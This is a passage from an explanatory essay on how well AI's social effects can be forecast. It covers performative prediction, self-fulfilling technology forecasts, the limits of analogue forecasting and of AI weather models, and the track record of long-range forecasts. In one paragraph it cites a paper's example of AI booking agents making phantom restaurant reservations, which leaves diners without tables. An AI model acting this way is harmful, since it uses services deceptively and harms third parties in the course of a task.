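Machine-learning researchers face the same problem with systems that make many predictions. A bank's model may classify a borrower as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, call predictions that influence their own targets "performative". Companies usually cope by retraining the model on new data, deploying it and repeating the process. A model is "performatively stable", the machine-learning counterpart of p = f(p), if retraining on the data that results from its use gives the same model back.

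The table applies this procedure to the three examples. In each round, the forecaster publishes the true probability that resulted from the previous forecast.

| Example | Forecasts in rounds 1 to 5 | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54% | Settles at 50% |
| Investment, starting low | 40%, 38%, 36%, 34%, 31% | Settles at 15% |
| Investment, starting high | 60%, 62%, 64%, 66%, 69% | Settles at 85% |
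| Ban at 50% | 80%, 10%, 90%, 10%, 90% | Never settles |

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ is the least curvature of the error function, and β is the fastest its slope can change. For squared error the condition becomes ε < 1, so raising the forecast by one percentage point must move the true probability by less than one point. In the job-loss example ε is 0.6, and each round removes 40% of the remaining error. The investment curve is too steep in the middle to meet the condition, which is why the starting point matters in that example.

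*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) later relaxed these requirements for responses that include a part unaffected by the forecast, like the 0.8 in the job-loss example. It proves that retraining can then settle on a stable forecast even when the forecast has a strong influence, provided that each update shrinks the predictions enough. But the stable forecast is generally wrong. If the job-loss forecaster halved every new forecast, she would settle at 31%, while the true probability would be 62%.

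Hardt also shows how to calculate the correct forecast from two rounds of retraining. In the job-loss example, the sequence 80%, 32%, 61% is enough to work out f and reach 50% without further rounds. This works only if the response stays the same between rounds. If it keeps changing, there may be no single stable forecast.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who randomises can stay calibrated without knowing how people respond, even if their response jumps. In the ban example, she could publish 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half. Accidents would follow 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, which is half of all the forecasts. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. They would also be nearly useless, because they stay at about 50% while the true risk switches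 between 10% and 90%. Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. His method also needs many trials, and quadrupling their number only about halves the error.

Stable forecasts can also be bad because the data they produce never contradict them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable models to echo chambers. They distinguish learning, which means predicting the world as it is, from steering, which means pushing it into a state that is easier to predict. In the investment example, a forecaster who wanted the best Brier score would publish 3%. The true probability would then be about 10%, so her forecast would be too low, but her expected score would improve from 0.125 to 0.097 because the technology would be so likely to fail.

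A video site can retrain its recommendation model every night on millions of clicks. A forecast made in 2026 about society in 2075 can be checked against only one outcome, 49 years later. Until then, forecasters can revise it using only early signs and one another's opinions.

### Evidence that forecasts change technology

Moore's law is the best-known case of a technology forecast that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the US Semiconductor Industry Association used this trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which let firms, investors and governments plan around the same dates. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't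 match the predicted pace.

The roadmaps are good evidence that companies planned around the forecast. They don't show how much faster chips improved as a result, because there was no comparable industry without a roadmap. The target also had to be physically achievable, since no roadmap could have made airliners double their speed every two years. Chip makers could check their progress every year or two against a number they all wanted to reach. People who forecast AI's effect on society have no such number, and many people who hear their forecasts want different futures.

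Governments have also changed their AI spending because of forecasts. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason and understand language. Fear that Japan would dominate computing helped persuade Britain to start its Alvey research programme and the United States its Strategic Computing Initiative, both in 1983. The Japanese project ended without the commercial success its planners had hoped for, so Britain and the United States had based their research policy partly on a mistaken expectation.

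Pessimism can have similar effects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a gloomy assessment of AI's progress and prospects, and the council withdrew much of its funding for AI research. This probably slowed British research and made his pessimism partly self-fulfilling, although AI's supporters in other countries were disappointed too.

There is also direct evidence that a forecast about AI was one reason for creating a competitor to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, doesn't show whether AI would have advanced more slowly without OpenAI.

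The influence of more recent forecasts is mostly conjecture. US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario about an AI race between the United States and China. That shows the scenario reached a powerful reader, but not that it changed any policy. Sarma and colleagues state that optimistic AI forecasts attract funding and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. This is plausible, but Moore's law is their only worked example.

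Jedlička conjectures that people's expectation of extremely advanced AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists, a break he calls a "social singularity". If he is right, a forecast about AI capability could transform society even if it is wrong. He gives no example of this happening.

### Whether better models of people would solve the problem

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that forecasters cannot escape reflexivity by modelling people's reactions as well. The paper is about AI systems whose designers treat the rest of the world as fixed. In one of its examples, AI booking agents make phantom restaurant reservations, the restaurants' systems overbook in response, and diners go without tables while fully booked restaurants stand empty.

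They give three reasons why even a very capable system could not predict how others will adapt to it. Deploying it creates situations that have never existed, so there are no data about them. People who expect a prediction may change their behaviour because of it. The possible combinations of behaviour by people, institutions and other AI systems are too numerous to model. These reasons also apply to human forecasters.

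Reactions to the prediction are less of an obstacle than Trivedi and colleagues suggest. The fixed-point theorem shows that a correct forecast can exist despite them, and Perdomo's result shows that forecasters can stay calibrated without knowing what the reactions will be. The many combinations of behaviour don't rule out forecasts of totals either, just as an insurer can estimate next year's road accidents without modelling every driver. The combinations matter more where a small difference can move a whole society into another state, as it can for the investors when the forecast is near 50%.

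The lack of data is harder to overcome. Perdomo's method requires many trials of the same response, and Hardt's shortcut requires at least two rounds in which the response stays the same. Traffic apps and video sites have this data because similar situations recur every day. Nobody has watched a society adopt highly capable AI even once, so a model of how people will react must rely on evidence from other situations.

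Trivedi and colleagues add that even a perfect predictor should not impose outcomes on people who have had no chance to contest them. That is a good objection to governing by forecast, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast would be correct. They also describe people's adaptations as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". For example, when employers use AI to screen job applications, applicants will probably rewrite their CVs to suit it. Predicting how many will do so, and how employers will respond, requires experience of similar cases.

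## Why does predicting complex systems depend on prior examples?

Forecasters need experience of similar cases when they have no reliable laws to calculate from. Astronomers can date a total solar eclipse in 2099 because they know the law of gravity and can measure where the Sun, Earth and Moon are now. Babylonian astronomers had no such law, but centuries of records showed them that eclipses of the Moon tend to recur after about 18 years. *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) describes both methods. In the second, forecasters treat the past as "a full-scale model of the system" and look up what happened last time.

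Most social prediction has to rely on prior examples. Economists have useful theories, but no equations for society that stay the same for decades, and the Lucas critique explains why even well-tested relationships can stop holding.

Knowing the laws does not guarantee a long forecast either. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well, but the atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small differences grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, an initial error of δ₀ grows after T days to

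δ(T) = δ₀ × 2^(T/d)

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, estimated that small errors in a weather forecast double every 2.5 days, according to *System Predictability Assessed by Low Wavenumber Fourier Components and Analogue Pair Progression* (Liddle, Moosmüller and Lewis, 2023). At that rate, making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a forecast by only about 25 days. The usual estimate is that weather patterns can be predicted at most 10 to 14 days ahead. But for someone who has only past cases to predict from, the main obstacle, rather than chaos, is finding a case that is similar enough.

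### How many past cases a forecast needs

Analogue forecasting is the simplest way to predict from past cases. A forecaster can use it to predict tomorrow's weather without any theory of weather, by searching the records for the day most like today and predicting whatever happened next.

Suppose that D independent quantities, or dimensions, describe a system, and that a good match must be within a fraction e of each quantity's range. Dividing every range into 1/e equal intervals gives (1/e)ᴰ possible combinations. By a result called Kac's lemma, the average time between visits to a state is one divided by the state's probability. If all the combinations are equally likely, the number of past cases a forecaster needs is therefore about

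M ≈ (1/e)ᴰ

With e = 0.1, that is a thousand cases for three dimensions and ten billion for ten. The table converts these numbers into years of daily records.

| Dimensions | Match within 10% of the range | Match within 50% of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 days (2.7 years) | 8 days |
| 10 | 10 billion days (27 million years) | 1,024 days (2.8 years) |
| 20 | 10²⁰ days (2.7 × 10¹⁷ years) | 1 million days (2,900 years) |

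Accepting worse matches makes the search much shorter, but Cecconi and colleagues point out that mediocre matches are usually little help in predicting what comes next. *Contraction versus Recurrence* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 dimensions, above which the search for analogues gets sharply worse.

Lorenz tried the method on the real atmosphere in 1969. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability* reports that he compared over 400,000 pairs of atmospheric states from 1963 to 1967 and found no good match. Even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as the average pair.

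More data has helped only a little. Liddle and colleagues searched 38 winters, from 1979 to 2016, for similar states of the atmosphere by comparing the altitudes at which air pressure falls to certain levels. The closest pair differed by 72.7 metres, almost half the 155.2 metres at which two states lose all resemblance.

In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two weather patterns that matched to within measurement error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* cites his result to explain why past El Niño years are a poor guide to the next one. According to the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology, close matches are unlikely unless forecasters study a single variable in a small area or reduce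 the problem to three dimensions or fewer.

How well a system can be predicted from its past depends on how many effective dimensions it has, which can be far fewer than its variables. Cecconi and colleagues simulated two versions of a simple model of the atmosphere, one with 20 variables and one with 21. The larger version was easier to predict because its variables moved together so closely that it had only about 3.1 effective dimensions, compared with 6.6 for the smaller version. Even ten million recorded states of the smaller version were too few to find a match within 1%.

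Tides are the best practical example of a complex system that can be predicted from past records. The detailed motion of seawater is turbulent and has a huge number of dimensions, but the water level in a harbour has only three or four effective ones. Nineteenth-century navigators could therefore use tide tables based on earlier measurements, although nobody could solve the equations for a real coastline. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin later built a machine of gears and pulleys that predicted tides by adding up 10 or 20 regular cycles. Whether precedents are enough to forecast a society depends partly on whether the quantity being forecast has few effective dimensions, like the tide, or many, like the weather.

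### Why machine-learned weather models work

In the past few years, AI models trained on past weather have overtaken the leading physics-based systems on most standard measures. This seems to contradict the arithmetic, since *Prediction and Inference* (2024) estimates that the atmosphere has between 1,000 and 10,000 effective dimensions, and the models learn from only about 40 years of data.

This is probably because AI weather models don't need a past day when the whole atmosphere looked like it does today. FourCastNet, an early model of this kind, predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours, and so on. Over six hours, the weather in a place depends mainly on conditions nearby, and the same physics applies everywhere. The records from 1979 to 2015 contain about 54,000 six-hourly snapshots, each with about a million grid points,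 so a model trained on them has an enormous number of examples of common patterns, such as a cold front moving over land.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how the AI weather model FourCastNet performs when its training data lacks strong storms. They trained one version on all the data. For a second version, they removed every snapshot that contained a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 to 5), a quarter of the data. For a third, the control, they removed the same number of snapshots but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

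The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well, although they underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms failed. When a storm was already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. A cyclone is stronger when its central pressure is lower, and in this dataset Category 5 means a pressure below 970 hectopascals. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms put Lee's pressure above 980. This version was as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and weak storms, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

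Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that left out strong storms from only one ocean region, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions did much better in that region because they could learn from cyclones elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though many had equally low pressure, because different physical processes drive them.

A real storm gave similar results. In April 2024, Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the models' training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two of three AI models had forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Similar storms had brought as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and the models had apparently learned from those. The researchers call this "translocation". They found no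 evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

Models based on known physical laws still have an advantage where prior examples are lacking. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 250,000 local records for heat, cold and wind from 2020. Most of the AI models they tested forecast temperature better overall than the leading physics-based model, but the physics-based model was better on the records. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts could not go far beyond the most extreme value in the training data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports a similar weakness in an AI model that was better than traditional models on typical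 storm tracks but worse on rare sudden turns.

AI forecasts of cyclones have improved quickly since then. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 41 storms in 2025. The best AI model predicted storm positions better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of them, though it still tended to underestimate peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a newer model that also learned from a worldwide database of past cyclones. Its forecasts of storms' track, strength and size are as good as those other leading models make a day or more later. But these models had many earlier cyclones to learn from.

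Meteorologists can even simulate examples that have never occurred. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With these changes, the simulated storm took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Researchers can trust such a storm as much as they trust the weather model. Nobody has a model of society good enough to produce realistic examples of a world with highly capable AI.

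### The Fragile Families Challenge

Social scientists have also tested how well people can predict from many past cases. Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge and published its results in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The data came from a long-running study of thousands of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. Using information from the child's birth to age nine, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took job training. The organisers scored the teams on outcomes they had withheld.

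*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the teams predicting grades had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and the actual grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best entry had an R² of 0.19, where 0 is the score for giving every child the average grade and 1 is the score for perfect prediction. Its squared errors were 19% smaller than with the average, so its typical error was only about 10% smaller.

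The organisers compared the entries with a simple benchmark that used four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries, many of which used complex machine-learning methods, were only slightly better than the benchmark. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* explains that comparing scores between outcomes is harder, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others. In the training data, 21% of cases involved a layoff but only 6% involved an eviction.

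The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites the Challenge to argue that AI cannot make central planning work. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises his view that the teams did "only slightly better" than chance at predicting the following year. That description is too harsh, because the teams were predicting six years ahead and their results were close to the benchmark's, not to chance. Sunstein's main argument doesn't depend on this comparison. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that nobody can collect enough data to predict what happens when many complex systems interact. He accepts that AI with very rich data might still give accurate probability ranges.

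To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Some error is irreducible because children who look identical in the data get different grades. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but her father died after the last survey used for prediction, and she eventually dropped out of school. Charles was predicted to average 3.15 out of 4 but got 1.75, because he spent that term taking online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

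Learning error arises because forecasters have too few cases to work out the average grade for each kind of child. Collecting more facts about each child can reduce irreducible error but increase learning error. Even if each of the 12,942 facts were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Lorenz had the same problem with the atmosphere.

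Lundberg and colleagues studied only one outcome in detail, but they speculate that most life outcomes will be similarly hard to predict. They expect exceptions for very short-term forecasts and for outcomes whose earlier values are a good guide to later ones. Different data might also help. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, researchers used language models to predict the cognitive ability and education of Britons born in 1958 from essays they had written. The predictions were about as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessment, but the researchers were unsure whether this would hold for other generations and countries.

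Averages are also easier to predict than individual cases. Researchers can estimate the average grade of a large group of children well even if they can't predict any one child's. AI's effect on the world is a single case, so researchers can't average it over many worlds.

### AI as a single case

No society has gone through the arrival of highly capable AI from beginning to end, so forecasters have no completed cases to learn from. They also have just one world history to observe, and the countries in it are only partly separate cases because they use the same few companies' models, trade with each other and copy each other's laws.

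According to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, learning from data requires that the data contain a pattern and that the pattern recur in a similar enough context. Fagan (2022) applies these two conditions to law in *The Un-Modeled World* and argues that human innovation keeps breaking the second. If a go champion changed the rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the AI system AlphaGo until it had retrained. AI could similarly change the context of social forecasts, especially if it speeds up other inventions.

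Forecasters might not need completed cases if future years resemble those already on record. FourCastNet learned from six-hour steps, and a model could similarly learn how societies change from one year to the next, using records of many countries over many years. Researchers could then run it forward 50 times. But if AI changes society far beyond what those records cover, the model could fail as FourCastNet did with Hurricane Lee, by forecasting a return to normal just as the change was accelerating.

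A stronger objection is that most parts of the process have happened many times before. Households and firms have adopted hundreds of technologies, some within a few years and others over decades. Economists have followed the careers of workers who lost their jobs when factories closed. Legislatures have regulated medicines, cars and aircraft, often after accidents. The Dubai storm had no precedent in Dubai, but forecasters did not need one. Forecasters can also choose targets that are more predictable, as tides are, such as the size of an age group in a population projection.

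This is a good reason to think history offers some evidence about AI, but how much depends on whether the same processes are at work. FourCastNet could learn about Atlantic cyclones from Pacific ones, but not from storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. Similarly, a recession may be a poor guide to unemployment caused by AI, even if the unemployment rate is identical. Firms usually hire again when a recession ends, but they may have no reason to do so if AI can do the work more cheaply.

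Forecasters also lose information when they recombine the parts, because separate records don't show how the parts affect one another. For example, if 10% of past technologies spread very fast, 10% caused lasting job losses and 10% escaped effective regulation, all three outcomes will occur together 0.1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if each always comes with the other two. The separate records fit both possibilities, even though the combination is a hundred times as likely in one as in the other. To tell which is closer to the truth, forecasters need cases in which they can observe all three outcomes together. The number of cases they need rises quickly with detail. If each of the three parts has ten possible levels, there are 30 levels to study separately but 1,000 combinations.

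Workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines could often move to work that machines couldn't do, and records of their later wages reflect this. If AI takes over many occupations at once, forecasts based on those records could be too optimistic. The forecasts could also be too pessimistic, because sudden job losses across many occupations might bring regulation much sooner than the slower losses of the past did.

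## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

People have made long-range forecasts for decades, often without reliable laws or close precedents, so their results show how much those difficulties matter. Most arguments about the record rely on examples, with believers listing old predictions that came true and sceptics listing famous failures. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) quotes the US National Academies' judgement that experts of all kinds have "an almost unblemished record of incorrectly forecasting" what technologies do in the long run. That may be right, but it is an impression rather than a count. To check it, somebody has to collect old forecasts without selecting them by whether they came true, and score them all.

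### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for accuracy scores for past long-range forecasts. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts. His main conclusion was that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises because most of them are so hard to score.

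Vague wording is the most obvious problem in judging long-range forecasts. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether they were right depends on how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. A forecast from 1972 that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was about 3% too high. The error is larger when measured by the change in concentration. The forecast implied a rise of about 53 parts per million between 1972 and 2000, and the actual rise was about 42, so the predicted rise was about a quarter too high.

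Even a forecast with precise numbers can be ambiguous. Muehlhauser counts a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 among those clear enough to score. New cars sold in 2000 averaged about 28.5, but all cars on the road averaged about 22.

Other forecasts are hard to check because nobody kept the right records. When researchers tried to score a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, they found two sources with figures for other years but none for 2000. Most old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Usually nobody recorded a baseline either, so it is hard to tell difficult forecasts from obvious ones. Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers of even the best-known exercises ever went back to check, so forecasters may not have tried very hard.

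### Technology forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which included a well-known list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright assessed the list in 2002. He asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener were thinking. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades.

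About 45% of the forecasts passed. Kahn and Wiener were right about the widespread use of computers in business and about satellites that broadcast directly to homes. They were wrong about human hibernation lasting months and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations would arrive by 2000. His best evidence is a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave roughly even odds, "give or take a factor of five". That implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the main list higher probabilities still. If they gave each innovation on the main list a 90% chance and 45 arrived, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

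This shows that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but not that they knew nothing about the future. Many of the innovations were radical, and no one asked other experts in 1967 how many to expect. If informed people at the time would have expected 20, then 45 was impressive. Some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were too vague for the judges to agree on. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields.

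In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Here too, forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about weapons and other physical equipment. Kott and Perconti rated overall accuracy as quite high, but Muehlhauser lists their study among those with many of the problems he describes, so that rating is hard to interpret.

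Muehlhauser also commissioned a study of long-range forecasts from Carie Mullins, who had worked on an earlier large assessment. Her team registered its plan in advance and published its data, but ran into the same difficulties. For example, to check a 1967 forecast that the United States would have 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, the team had to choose between two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Mullins compared the forecasters with random guessing, but Muehlhauser found her model of a random guess unconvincing.

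Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, takes a more favourable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He commissioned the research firm Arb to check predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive and Heinlein's was poor, and he saw no strong reason to dismiss long-range forecasting based on the results. But these writers may be famous partly because some of their predictions came true, and they made many of their predictions casually and without probabilities.

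These assessments give some reason to think that people can foresee new technology decades ahead, particularly in computing. They provide much less evidence about whether people can foresee societal transformation.

### Forecasts of nuclear powers and borders over 25 years

The best evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who is known for scoring experts' predictions. Muehlhauser quotes him as having written that there was no evidence people could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, apart from "the excruciatingly obvious" and some lucky hits. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later scored the answers to questions he had asked in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022.

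Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions of moderate difficulty. Naming the president of the United States 25 years ahead would be too hard, and judging in 1988 whether Pakistan or Iceland was more likely to build a nuclear weapon would be too easy. They chose to ask whether countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and whether borders would move or regions secede, because these things change slowly and have known warning signs. A variable qualified only if it changed in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years.

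Thirteen people answered the nuclear questions in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. The 1997 group had 34 forecasters, including 11 nuclear specialists and 9 specialists in borders and secession. The rest were highly educated people from other fields. Each group considered 21 possible nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders. For each question, they gave the probability of a change within 5, 10 and 25 years.

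Three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including those about Sudan, Russia and Ukraine, and Serbia and Kosovo.

The table shows the forecasters' average Brier scores. The base-rate columns show the score for giving every case the same probability, set to the rate at which changes actually occurred. This baseline is demanding because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that rate.

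| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists were clearly better than the other forecasters. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't. The others gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a change a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. One of the 1997 forecasters wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring nuclear weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea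 did so in 2006.

Specialists in borders had no such advantage. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 37% to the border changes that happened, slightly below the 41% from everyone else. Both groups still did better than the base rate, so they could somewhat distinguish risky borders from safe ones. But their errors grew over time about two and a half times as fast as errors on the nuclear questions.

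Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the underlying science. Building a bomb requires particular materials, facilities and skills, and specialists know how long each step takes. Political scientists have no equally reliable explanation of why borders change.

Curves fitted to the scores can be extended beyond 25 years. Soon after the 50-year mark, forecasters on the border questions would do no better than if they had answered 50% every time, while the nuclear specialists would still beat that standard after a century. However, the curves are based on only three forecast horizons. The 50% standard is also easy to beat when events are rare, since a forecaster who ruled out any new nuclear-armed state would have scored 0.12 over 25 years.

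Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The groups were small, and the forecasters classed themselves as specialists. They spent about a minute on each country. They could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, so they rounded most small risks down to zero, and zero made up 65% of all answers. Above all, the researchers had chosen slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a chance of success, and they describe the result as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

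The number of separate events is also very small. The specialists' advantage on the changes that occurred depends on three countries, two of which tested weapons within weeks of each other. The advantage remained when Tetlock and colleagues treated only those countries as hard cases, although that analysis still relied on the same three events. The study shows that people can sometimes forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it includes too few events to estimate how often.

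### How small risks add up over a century

In 1997 Tetlock also asked his forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Questions like this require forecasters to add up a small risk over a long time. If an event has the same probability f every year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is

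P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

With a risk of 1% a year, the probability over a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634

or 63.4%. People who simply add the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

The nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% for the first ten years and 40% for the full century. These figures are consistent, because a 5% risk in each of ten decades compounds to about 40%. The other forecasters gave 13% for the first decade and 42% for the century, although a 13% risk in each decade would compound to about 75%. The comparison is rough, since group averages don't compound exactly, but it suggests that the specialists' forecasts for the two periods were more consistent with each other.

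A forecast can be consistent and still have the wrong yearly figure, and a small error in that figure matters a great deal over a century. A 0.5% yearly risk of nuclear war gives a 39% risk over 100 years, while a 2% yearly risk gives 87%. The record since 1997 is barely enough to distinguish between the two, because even at 2% a year there would be a 60% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war.

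The specialists had thought nuclear war less likely than the others did, and they scored better because none occurred between 1997 and 2022. If one had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Scores from a single run of history can therefore favour people who underestimated the risk of a disaster that happened not to occur.

### Population and climate projections

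Some forecasts over several decades have done much better. In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the projection was about 3% too high. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion, on Muehlhauser's list, was off by about 4%.

Population has a lot of inertia because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years are alive now, and death rates usually change slowly. Errors for individual countries also partly cancel out in the world total. Demographers have found fertility hard to predict because it depends on people's choices. American demographers of the 1930s expected the US population to stop growing soon, and they did not foresee the baby boom. In the early 1990s, the UN assumed in its main projections that countries with low birth rates would return to about 2.1 children per woman, the level that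 keeps a population stable. South Korea's rate instead fell to 0.72 by 2023.

An error in forecasting fertility has little effect on the projected number of adults for 20 years, then compounds. At 0.72 children per woman, each generation is about a third the size of the one before. If that rate lasted, the grandchildren's generation would be about an eighth the size of the grandparents'. Population projections are therefore good about one generation ahead and much weaker several generations ahead.

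Climate models show the same division between what people choose and what they don't. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 projections of global temperature made between 1970 and 2007 with what happened afterwards. Ten were consistent with the observed warming.

A projection can be wrong because the modellers misunderstood the climate or because they expected the wrong emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming in each projection by the extra heat that its assumed greenhouse gases and other influences would trap, then compared the result with the same ratio for the real world. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

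The middle of James Hansen's three scenarios from 1988 projected considerably faster warming than actually occurred, mainly because he assumed higher emissions of methane and of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer. Governments had agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs, after scientists warned about the ozone layer. For a given amount of extra heat, Hansen's model warmed about as much as the real climate did.

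Hansen therefore made a good conditional forecast, but anyone who took his middle scenario as the most likely future would have had a poor prediction of the temperature. Climate scientists usually leave emissions as an assumption because they can't use physics to predict what governments and consumers will do.

AI's effect on society has some inertia too, because power stations, for example, take years to build. But no law like the conservation of energy limits how fast firms reorganise or what voters will tolerate. Most questions about AI's long-run effects therefore seem more like forecasting emissions or fertility than forecasting how the climate responds to heat.

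### Forecasts of AI capability

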